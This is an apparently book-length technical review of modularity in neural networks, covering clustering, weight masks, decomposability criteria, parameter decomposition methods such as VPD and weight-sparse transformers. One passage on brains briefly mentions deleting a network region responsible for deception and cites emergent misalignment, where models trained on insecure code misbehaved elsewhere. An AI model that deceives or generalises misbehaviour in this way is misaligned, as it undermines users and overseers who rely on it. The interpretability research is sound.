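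At $Q = 0.35$ the groups showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$, where about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections remain in each direction. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, also found that specialisation was still weak at scores above 0.4, using groups of 25 neurons. One likely reason is that each connection carries a number rather than a single bit, so even a few dozen connections can pass far more information than "odd" or "even".

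### Clusters in trained networks

Nobody had built the networks in Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, out of two halves. The researchers wanted to know whether groups would appear anyway. They treated each trained network as a graph, with the size of each weight as the strength of a link, and used an algorithm to divide the neurons into $k$ clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$. They scored the division by its normalised cut:

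$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{link strength from } X_i \text{ to other clusters}}{\text{total link strength of the neurons in } X_i}$$

Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that connects to other clusters. Any uneven set of weights will form some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and scored the shuffled networks the same way.

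The figures below are for simple networks trained on pictures of digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The researchers pruned each network, deleting the smallest weights until only a tenth remained, then divided it into ten clusters. They trained some of the networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step.

| Training data | Dropout | Link strength leaving a cluster, trained network | The same after shuffling |
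|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 71% | 74% |
| MNIST | Yes | 67% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 70% | 73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 65% | 73% |

Of the 40 networks behind this table, 39 were more clustered than all 320 of their shuffled versions, so the effect is real, but it is small. About two thirds of the link strength still crosses the boundaries between clusters, and an engineer would hardly call such clusters modules. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that version, only one in ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was more clustered than all its shuffled versions. The 2021 paper reported that combining dropout with pruning reliably produced clusters on CIFAR-10, and that six well-known networks trained on ImageNet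 were also more clustered than their shuffled versions.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained some networks on pairs of small pictures, placed side by side, to add the two digits shown and give the last digit of the sum. Other networks were given two pictures of the same digit and trained to name it. Addition lets a network process the halves separately before combining them, and the adding networks were more clustered than the others relative to their shuffles, though not in absolute terms. This is indirect evidence that a network's structure reflects what it computes. But the n-cut depends only on the weights, so it can't show what any cluster does, and the two-digit experiments give good reason not to guess a cluster's function.

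### An addition learned twice

A more direct approach is to choose a job and look for the weights that do it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask, an on/off switch for each weight, to maintain performance on a single job while turning off as many weights as possible. They treated the weights left on as the module for that job. They masked weights rather than clustering neurons because two jobs can use the same neuron but different weights.

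Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use different modules for different jobs and the same module for the same job, two properties that programmers take for granted. They found reasonably good evidence of the first. In a network trained to add and multiply two-digit numbers, the masks for the two operations shared few weights in the middle layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

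To test reuse, they trained networks to take four numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ and output the last two digits of both $a+b$ and $c+d$. A programmer would write one addition function and call it twice, but the networks learned addition separately for each sum. When the researchers deleted every weight that the mask for $a+b$ had kept, a plain feedforward network's accuracy on $a+b$ fell to 20%, but it still got $c+d$ right 94% of the time. An LSTM processes its input over several steps, so it could have done the sums one after the other. After the same deletion, it got $a+b$ right 2% of the time and $c+d$ right 100% of the time.

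These two adders would do well on an edit test, since an engineer can remove one with almost no effect on the other. They are much less convenient for prediction or repair, because someone who finds a fault in one can't be sure whether the other has it, and fixing one doesn't change the other.

Csordás and colleagues suggest an explanation. To use one adder for both sums, a network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, then send the results to different outputs. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, so moving two inputs without changing how they are represented is hard to learn. This may be easier for transformers because they apply the same weights at every token position. That would fit Makou and colleagues' finding that rare and common tokens go through the same computation.

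Reuse also affects how well a network handles new combinations. Csordás and colleagues trained networks, including an LSTM and a transformer, to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP", with every kind of combination included in the training data. They then trained masks on a restricted set of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared with "twice" and similar words. The masked networks were much less accurate on the missing combinations, and in the LSTM the masks had removed almost half of the final-layer weights for the output "JUMP". If the networks had applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, the masks would have kept that rule and the masked networks would still have handled "jump twice". The networks had apparently learned some combinations as separate patterns. This counts against premise 3, because nobody can work out the behaviour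 of such a combination from the contracts of its parts.

Later researchers have kept the masks but used them more cautiously. Béna and Goodman used them as one of their three measures and pointed out that training a mask can produce a well-performing subnetwork even from a network with random weights. Because the mask is itself trained, it may create a module that was not there before. Béna and Goodman checked that masks worked substantially better on their trained networks than on random ones.

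### Decomposition as a testable property

A mask that preserves accuracy on a set of test examples can still change the answers on harder inputs. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a formal criterion for when a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, can be divided. The paper concentrates on the inputs where division is most likely to change the answer.

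A classifier's decision boundary consists of the inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted class. Its neighbourhood $N_\tau$ contains every input within distance $\tau$ of the boundary. Lee and colleagues replace the classifier with several components, each of which gives a score for one class, and the class with the highest score becomes the answer. Write $S$ for the neurons of the original network and $S_i$ for those that component $i$ uses. The network counts as decomposable if

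$$\Pr\big[\text{the two answers differ} \mid x \in N_\tau\big] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|} \le \gamma, \qquad \frac{|S_i|}{|S|} \le 1-\eta$$

for every component $i$ and every other component $j$. The bound $\varepsilon$ limits how often the divided network disagrees with the original near the boundary. The bound $\gamma$ limits how far any two components overlap, and $\eta$ is the share of the network that every component must do without. If $\varepsilon$ were the only condition, a researcher could copy the whole network once per class and call the copies components.

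Their procedure for finding and checking such components, called SAVED, has four steps:

1. Make a copy of the network for each class, with one output for that class's score and another for the highest score among the other classes.
2. Create inputs close to the boundary. The program alters an example until the predicted class flips, then repeatedly halves the gap between the original and the altered version.
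3. For each copy, learn a mask that deletes about half of the neurons. The remaining weights stay frozen.
4. Put the components together and check the three conditions, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.3$.

Nobody can compute the distance to the boundary directly, so the check in the last step uses the 20% of examples where the classifier's top two scores are closest.

Lee and colleagues tried this on two tasks with a small version of BERT, an early transformer. The tasks were sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and news stories into four topics (AG News). For comparison, they also made components with Wanda, an existing method for shrinking networks.

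| Task | Method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | All conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| AG News | SAVED | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED, with masks that start by favouring large weights | 12.7% | 0.92 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, deleting single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, deleting whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.99 | No |

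Wanda's 14 components overlap so much that they are practically the same subnetwork, even though its 1% disagreement looks like the best result. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10 in every configuration. Every change that brought the components' answers closer to the original's also increased their overlap.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely keep their boundaries when divided, while vision models often do not. Their results support a narrower claim, since one language task passed and the other failed by a wide margin. They suggest that vision models spread the information about each class over many shared features. That is plausible, but three datasets are too few to separate the effect of the subject matter from that of the number of classes or the training method. DeiT, one of the vision models, is also a transformer, so architecture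 can't fully explain the difference.

Even in the successful case, DBPedia-14, the components are only about as distinct as random halves of the network would be. Their largest overlap was 0.36, and two halves chosen at random have an expected overlap of one third, because a quarter of the neurons fall in both halves and three quarters in at least one. This rules out the components being copies of one another, but it doesn't show that each category has its own place in the network. The 14 components, each half the size of the original network, also add up to seven times its size, which matters for premise 4.

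The separate components also vary a lot in quality. Near the boundary, the best one disagreed with the original on 1.7% of inputs and the worst on 50.7%. The combined classifier still passes because the other components' scores usually outweigh the error. Anyone who moved the worst component to another system, as Rajan's laboratory hopes to do, would have almost no usable guarantee of how it behaves.

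Csordás and colleagues had earlier found weights in CIFAR-10 classifiers that served a single class. When they removed the weights used only for aeroplanes, the network began to mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, but it classified other pictures about as well as before. This result is compatible with the failure on images if each class has a few weights of its own but the classes share most of the network. An engineer could then selectively damage the network's ability to recognise one class, but could not extract that ability.

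There is no obvious way to extend the criterion to chatbots. A language model formally chooses one of tens of thousands of tokens at each step, but a component for the word "the" would have little use.

### When separate parts should form

Theory can help explain why results differ so much between tasks. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose activations can't be negative and which keep their activations and weights as small as possible. It shows that neurons in these networks specialise under a weaker condition than the one many people expected, which was that the properties they represent are statistically independent.

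Take two quantities, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that each range from $-1$ to $1$, average zero and are uncorrelated. A neuron for $s_1$ alone has to add a constant of 1 to keep its activation from going negative, and so does a neuron for $s_2$. A mixed neuron computes $s_1 + s_2 + b$, and $b$ has to offset the lowest sum that ever occurs. The other costs cancel, so the mixed neuron is cheaper only if

$$b^2 < 1^2 + 1^2 = 2$$

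If the data include a case where both quantities are $-1$, then $b = 2$ and $b^2 = 4$, so separate neurons are more efficient. If instead the sum of the two quantities never falls below $-1.2$, then $b = 1.2$ and $b^2 = 1.44$, so mixing is more efficient. A mixed neuron can also subtract one quantity from the other, so the result depends on whether the data reach all four corners of the rectangle of possible combinations. If they do, the most efficient network has separate neurons, even when the quantities are correlated.

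Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact version of this for simple linear networks that reproduce their input, and show that removing a single data point can turn the best solution from separate to mixed. They also tested non-linear networks, including one that saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. When all combinations of region and position occurred, different neurons handled the two answers. Removing combinations from the corners of the range made neurons mix the two answers heavily, but removing the diagonal did not.

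The theory assumes that a network has more neurons than quantities to represent, so it predicts mixed neurons even where superposition isn't needed. It is also relevant to the prediction test, because a network is more likely to mix properties when some combinations of them are missing from the training data.

Ordinary training may fail to separate parts even when the data are ideal. The networks of Dorrell and colleagues did so on the lit-pixel task only under the special constraints on activations and weights. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, help to explain why. Developers commonly add weight decay to the loss, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that a network has to pass on two numbers, $a$ and $b$, through two neurons. It can give each number its own neuron, or it can mix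 them at right angles as in the earlier two-neuron example, with $0.6a + 0.8b$ in one neuron and $0.8a - 0.6b$ in the other. The squared weights into the neurons add up to

$$1^2 + 1^2 = 2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.6^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^2 + (-0.6)^2 = 2$$

so weight decay gives no reason to prefer the separate version. There are infinitely many such mixtures and very few separate solutions, and training will almost always end in a mixture.

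Qian and colleagues trained a network with four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and four outputs. Each output was a complicated function of only one input. During training, they added random noise to each neuron with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$, where $h$ is the neuron's activation. With $\alpha = 0$, the noise variance was the same for every neuron, and the network mixed the four computations. With $\alpha = 1$ or $2$, more active neurons were noisier, and the connections formed four separate channels.

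They worked out that the noise acts like an extra penalty on the loss, which for one hidden layer is proportional to

$$\sum_i |h_i|^\alpha \sum_j w_{ji}^2$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. For $\alpha = 0$ this is just weight decay on those outgoing weights. For larger $\alpha$ it charges most for neurons that are both very active and strongly connected. Developers can add the penalty directly and avoid the noise, which harmed accuracy when it was strong. Qian and colleagues call it a weighted-activity regulariser.

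However, the number of training examples needed for modules to appear grows exponentially with the number of separate jobs. Four jobs need a manageable number, but if the same rule holds for language models, nobody could collect enough examples for the thousands of jobs they do. But networks that started out with separate channels learned new tasks of this kind faster and generalised well beyond their training data.

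Scarce resources also affect specialisation. In the two-digit task, Béna and Goodman found that groups specialised more when they were small and had few connections between them. When both groups could see both digits, specialisation depended mainly on group size, and it appeared once a single group was too small to recognise both. It weakened when the two digits tended to be the same, since one then predicted the other. The link between scarcity and specialisation is slightly at odds with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which a shortage of dimensions made features overlap. Both may happen at once in a large network, with groups dividing the work while features overlap inside each group.

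### The comparison with brains

Some AI safety researchers expect large networks to develop modules by themselves because brains have them. Injury to a particular brain region can take away a person's speech or memory and leave much else intact. These researchers see brains as the natural starting point for predictions about artificial networks because both learn gradually and spread information over huge numbers of neurons.

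If the comparison holds, engineers might not need to understand a module in detail. They could find the region of a network most responsible for deception, for example, set its weights to zero, and retrain the rest to restore the abilities they want to keep. A more speculative plan is to train a network to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour collects in a module that engineers can delete. Emergent misalignment is a discouraging precedent, because models trained on insecure code also misbehaved outside programming.

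The main reply is that physical constraints favour modules in brains but not in standard networks. A long nerve fibre takes up space and energy, and signals take longer to travel along it, so it helps to keep neurons that work together close together. Béna and Goodman describe a hypothesis that the brain's modules arose as a by-product of evolutionary pressure to save space, energy and time. In a standard artificial layer, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next, and no connection uses more resources than any other. Qian and colleagues add that the brain's modules often form early in development, guided by a long evolutionary history, so they are not simply a result of learning.

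Neuroscientists have also begun to question how modular brains are. The comparison with brains therefore gives only weak reason to expect modules from ordinary training, and somewhat stronger reason to expect them when training penalizes connections.

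## Recovering components from a trained network's weights

Clustering groups neurons and masking switches individual weights on or off, so both can only find components that line up with neurons or weights. Under superposition, components may lie along other directions, so a network could have separable components that no grouping of neurons would reveal. Some researchers therefore compute new units for a trained network by decomposing either its activations or the weights that produce them.

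### Simpler functions for the network's signals

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to catalogue features, approximate an activation vector $x$ in two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one direction, and the matching number in $f$ is the strength of that feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

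The first term measures the error, and the second pushes most of the numbers in $f$ to zero. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes a feedforward layer's input and predicts that layer's output, so it can replace that step of the computation.

Researchers have also used these methods to draw diagrams of the features that led a model to a particular answer. But $\hat{x}$ never quite equals $x$. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that when researchers replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as it had after 10% of its training. Their core team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and is proposing a rival method, so they have a stake in the comparison.

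Their more basic objection is that the fitted function need not resemble the real one. Suppose a layer doubles a certain number, whatever the language of the text. A transcoder could reproduce the layer's output exactly using two features, one active on French and one on English. An engineer reading this description might expect to be able to switch off the doubling for French alone, but the network has no weights that do only that. Transcoders with more features tend to split them in this way, and in the extreme case a transcoder could have a separate feature for every training example.

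Engineers can add or subtract a feature's direction while the model runs instead of changing its weights, but the effect still depends on the later layers, which the catalogue doesn't cover.

### Writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $U_c V_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. Given an input $x$, it outputs $(V_c \cdot x)\,U_c$, which is the vector $U_c$ scaled by the dot product of $x$ and $V_c$. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, and one is the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the original matrix that the subcomponents don't account for. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

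Any matrix is the sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, so the method needs some standard for choosing among them. Goodfire's method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, builds on two methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which researchers had tried mainly on toy networks. VPD has four requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning | How training enforces it |
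|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The parts add up to the original weights | $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps $\Delta$ small |
| Minimality | The model needs as few parts as possible on any one input | A penalty on the parts' importance |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The output stays the same whichever unneeded parts one removes | Two penalties on changes in the output, one for random removals and one for adversarial removals |
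| Simplicity | Each part contains as little machinery as possible | Every part has rank one, and a penalty falls on parts that the model needs often |

The word "needs" gets its meaning from a second network, which Goodfire trains together with the subcomponents. It reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent $c$ a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay, and 0 means that removing any share of it should make no difference. To check these values, the training program multiplies each subcomponent by

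$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

and runs the model with the altered weights. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ always stays whole, whereas one with $g_c = 0$ keeps only the share $r_c$. The program then compares the altered model's probabilities for the next token with the original's, using a standard measure called KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree. The original model never changes during this process.

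The minimality penalty adds up $g_c^{\,p}$ over all subcomponents and tokens. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the penalty gradually comes closer to counting the subcomponents that the model needs. It cannot separate two jobs that share one subcomponent, however. Suppose that a subcomponent does one job on 250 tokens and an unrelated job on another 250. After a split, each of those tokens still needs one subcomponent, so the minimality penalty stays the same. The penalty for simplicity multiplies the number of tokens $n$ that need a subcomponent by $\log_2(1+n)$:

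$$500 \log_2 501 \approx 4{,}484 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2 \times 250 \log_2 251 \approx 3{,}986$$

The split now has a smaller penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues settled on this formula largely by trial and error, and they say the field has no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

### Removing every combination

Suppose that on some input, component A adds 5 to the output and component B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it by 5. A test that removes all the seemingly unneeded components at once would therefore classify both as unneeded. An engineer who later edited A would then change the output on an input where the test had classified A as unneeded. VPD classifies both as needed because it requires the output to stay the same when any subset of the unneeded components is removed, including A without B.

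This strict rule also lets engineers combine explanations. Suppose that the set of components $S_1$ explains the model's output on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ explains its output on $x_2$. Under the strict rule, a model built from both sets still gives roughly the right output on both inputs:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2)$$

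The lenient rule doesn't guarantee this. A decomposition could satisfy it with one made-up component per training example, each producing the right output for its own example when all the others are absent. This would be only a lookup table, and running several of its components together would produce nonsense.

Nobody can try every subset. In the model that Goodfire decomposed, nearly 9,800 subcomponents are unneeded at a typical token, which makes about $2^{9800}$ subsets, even without partial removals. SPD sampled the shares $r_c$ at random, but random samples can miss large failures. Suppose that 50 unneeded components each add 0.1 to a reading and another 50 each subtract 0.1. With random shares, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel, and the reading typically moves by

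$$0.1 \times \sqrt{100/12} \approx 0.29$$

Keeping all the pluses and removing all the minuses moves it by 5, but random sampling will almost never produce that combination. VPD therefore also uses gradient ascent, which adjusts the shares step by step in the direction that damages the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained without this search had serious failures that the search could expose.

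The same arithmetic shows why a perfect score is an unreasonable requirement. Under superposition, the noise from inactive circuits is usually harmless because it mostly cancels. But an unrestricted search could remove only the negative noise, which would make almost any decomposition fail, even a correct one. Bushnaq and colleagues want to catch systematic flaws rather than this kind of fine-tuning, so their evaluation has to use the same removals for a whole batch of texts. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

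### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Goodfire trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on ordinary text, then decomposed its 24 weight matrices into subcomponents, leaving out the table that converts tokens to and from lists of numbers. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. Processing a token required an average of 205, or 2.1% of these 10,000.

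Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text when they ran only some of the subcomponents. The last column below shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed subcomponents and random shares of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
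| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.94 to choosing among about 19. The subcomponents that are supposed to be sufficient therefore leave a noticeable error. The error looks worse in the last column than it is, because most of the later training produced only small improvements.

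Adversarial removals do far more damage. After 20 steps of the search, the KL divergence is 0.83, so the original model assigns a typical next token about 2.3 times the probability that the altered model does. The divergence rises to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, where the typical ratio exceeds $10^{17}$. These removals involve only subcomponents that the importance network had rated as at least partly dispensable.

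Each subcomponent thus has a contract of sorts. On inputs where its importance is zero, engineers can remove it, alone or with other unneeded subcomponents, and get roughly the same output. This supports premise 2 better than anything clustering has produced, because the contract covers a whole language model and applies to combinations of subcomponents. But a determined search can find cases where it fails, and it specifies only when a subcomponent can be removed, not what it contributes when it is needed.

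Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four feedforward layers at once. VPD damaged the model's predictions less for a given number of active parts. But they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output, and VPD no longer had a clear lead when they matched the training goals. The transcoders then did well mainly on the goal they were trained for, which was less true of VPD. The two methods' parts were about equally easy to interpret, judging by how often a language model could pick out the one text in a set that had not activated a given part.

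The methods differed more clearly when the number of available parts changed. Transcoders with more features available used more of them, and the new ones were mostly fragments of the old ones. VPD used about the same number of subcomponents with half the original allowance as with four times as many. This suggests that the number reflects the model and not just the method's settings, although two decompositions of equal size could still consist of different parts.

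### Six parts or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Using the lenient rule first, Bushnaq and colleagues found only six subcomponents behind this prediction, in two pathways. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the next position, and the other detects the verb "lost" and favours pronouns. Running only these six subcomponents raises the probability of "her" to 89.5%. They also work for "The lady lost".

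When an adversarial search sets how much of the subcomponents outside that circuit to keep, the probability of "her" falls below 0.05%. The circuit's six subcomponents promote "her" but do not suppress other parts of the network that promote other words. A second search, for a circuit that could withstand adversarial removals, kept 150 subcomponents, but the probability still dropped to 44.3%.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that much of the literature on circuits has this weakness, and they doubt that the masks of Csordás and colleagues would pass the test. If they are right, some rival circuits for the same behaviour may be different pieces of one larger circuit. An engineer who relied on the six-part circuit would badly mispredict what happens when other parts of the model change.

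A separate experiment happens to allow a small test of how the effects of removing two subcomponents combine. Given "< u , v", the model closes the bracket with a probability of 54.7%. Removing one subcomponent lowers this to 15.8%, dividing the odds by 6.4. Removing only a second one lowers it to 24.3%, dividing the odds by 3.8. If the two effects are independent, removing both should divide the odds by about 24 and leave a probability of 4.8%. The measured probability was 4.6%.

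That result is encouraging for premise 3, but it comes from one pair of subcomponents on one input. A more general reason for caution is that although subcomponents of the same matrix add up exactly, their effects need not add up after the non-linear step that follows. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 2)$ is 1, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-2)$ is 3. Bushnaq and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that their subcomponents interact more simply at these steps than they might have. Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given input, but not the rule connecting them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the diagram alone, and the prediction test remains open.

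### One behaviour in several attention heads

Attention layers contain several heads, which look back at earlier tokens in parallel. Researchers usually study one head at a time, but a subcomponent of an attention matrix can extend across all of them. Each head $h$ compares a query from the current token $x_t$ with a key from an earlier token $x_s$, and a high score makes it bring over more information from that token. Leaving aside the adjustment for distance, the score splits into contributions from pairs of subcomponents:

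$$\text{score}_h = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_{Q,c} \cdot x_t)\,\big(U^h_{Q,c} \cdot U^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_s)$$

The middle factor depends only on the weights, so researchers can see which pairs could matter before running any text through the model. The model's second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs.

One of these pairs makes the layer attend to the most recent tokens. Both subcomponents are active on nearly every token, and their weights span several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, whereas removing other query subcomponents changed little. Studying only the head that attends most strongly to the previous token would have missed the rest of the mechanism.

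The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation and line breaks, and together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Removing the query subcomponent to stop one behaviour would therefore disturb the other. It is useful for describing the network, but it is hardly a module because it has at least two functions.

Another pair detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". It sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so a contract for this pair would have to describe this mistake.

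### The emoticon edit

Goodfire also tested whether it could edit the model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face by writing "o" after the eyes, which are usually a colon or equals sign. Those characters have many other uses, so the edit had to apply only within emoticons.

Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and barely to the same character elsewhere. They picked one, kept the direction it reads, and replaced the direction it writes with one that makes the model output "o". The edit required no training, and the model began to produce surprised faces.

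For comparison, they trained two small additions to the same matrix with LoRA, a common method of light fine-tuning, using 10 examples for one and 947 for the other. In both cases the training rewarded the letter "o" and penalised changes to the surrounding text. Both LoRAs had smaller side effects than the manual edit on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon. Across the rest of the data, the manual edit did less damage than the LoRA trained on 10 examples but more than the one trained on 947. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the result more favourably, saying the edit has "similarly low levels" of side effects to fine-tuning, though it mentions a remaining gap.

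The edit partly passes the test. Someone who had read a description of one subcomponent predicted what changing it would do, which nobody could have done from a table of raw weights. But the edit also changed other behaviour, and nobody predicted by how much. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, since they chose a task where the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also note that this was the first editing technique they tried, and that the fourth layer may have caused some of the side effects by processing the altered signal.

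### The price of a decomposition

Judging by its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it describes. Goodfire trained it on 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. Multiplying weights by tokens gives a rough measure of computation, which suggests that training the importance network took about twice as much computation as training the original model. The adversarial searches took additional computation.

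This is well below the hundredfold overhead that Filan and Shah considered too high, but it counts only computation. People or other models still have to interpret the results, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150 subcomponents behind "her".

Qwen3-235B has about 3,500 times as many weights as Goodfire's model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger importance networks. If the importance network still had to be eight times the size of the model, Qwen3-235B would need one with almost two trillion weights. The researchers hope to make the method more efficient and expect it to need revision as they apply it to larger models. For now, the method gives premise 4 little support.

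### A cheaper way to factor the weights

Three months after VPD, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a method that needs no importance network. They approximate a weight matrix by a product of two others:

$$W \approx AB$$

Unit $i$ reads the input through column $i$ of $A$ and writes through row $i$ of $B$, so it is also a rank-one part. Because most entries of $A$ and $B$ are zero, each unit connects to relatively few of the layer's inputs and outputs. An algorithm from model compression fits the two matrices by minimising the average of $\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$ over sample activations $h$, with a fixed limit on the number of non-zero entries.

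The fit needs very little data. For one matrix in GPT-2 Small, 16,384 tokens were enough to keep the increase in loss below 0.001, whereas the transcoders needed about two million tokens to do as well. The resulting circuits also had fewer connections, partly because the method imposes sparse connections. As a control, Yan and colleagues factored the same matrix exactly into densely connected units, which needed more connections for the same effect.

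The loss can be low even when the parts match the real weights poorly. When $A$ and $B$ together had a quarter as many non-zero entries as $W$, their product differed from $W$ by about 41% of $W$'s size, yet the loss rose by only about 0.008. The product fits $W$ well in the directions that ordinary text uses and poorly elsewhere, so predictions for unusual inputs may suffer most. VPD instead explicitly records everything its subcomponents miss. Yan and colleagues also tested their circuits by simultaneously fixing all the other units at their averages. The six-part circuit for "her" passed a similar test.

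In an edit test on the prompt "The opposite of up is", an edit based on one unit raised the odds of "down" against "left" by about 24%, with almost no change on seven unrelated prompts. For an equal effect, this edit had smaller side effects than a LoRA but larger ones than an edit built directly from the prompt's activations. Seven prompts are too few to show that nothing else changed.

Yan and colleagues provide an outside check on VPD, though they are not neutral because they developed a competing method. They trained VPD on the same GPT-2 matrix for up to 1.6 billion tokens, but its loss never came within 0.001 of the other methods'. In their comparison of circuits, they therefore replaced it with a variant that reproduces the matrix's own output. The variant's stated training goal includes no adversarial removals, so the comparison doesn't test VPD's main idea. VPD's failure to match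 the other methods' loss is more informative, and it fits Goodfire's own finding that the needed subcomponents leave a noticeable error.

Yan and colleagues found that the new units also interact fairly broadly where their signals meet at a non-linear step, and they warn against treating every unit as separate. Errors build up across layers too. When the team replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44, about the same as for a model of that size trained from scratch with mostly zero weights. But the fine-tuning trained the model to predict text rather than to reproduce GPT-2, so the result is partly a new model. The largest model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, has about 400 times as many weights as Goodfire's model, and they replaced only one of its matrices.

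## Training networks so that their parts can be read

Decomposition looks for readable parts in a finished network. Developers can also train a network so that its own neurons and weights are easier to read. The methods range from adding one constraint on the weights to compiling a hand-written program into a transformer.

### A network made mostly of zeros

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers in which nearly every weight is zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to every number in the residual stream, so the network can freely spread a feature over many of those numbers. When each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a feature uses up scarce connections. Having fewer connections also leaves fewer interference weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity,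 and weight sparsity*, a post by a member of the team, describes this as the method's big advantage.

Training runs as usual, except that after every step the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and shrinks to the target over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also limited the activations, so that typically a quarter of them are nonzero at any point.

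Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code generated by other OpenAI models and tested them on 20 simple tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one task, it has to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because that determines which operation comes next.

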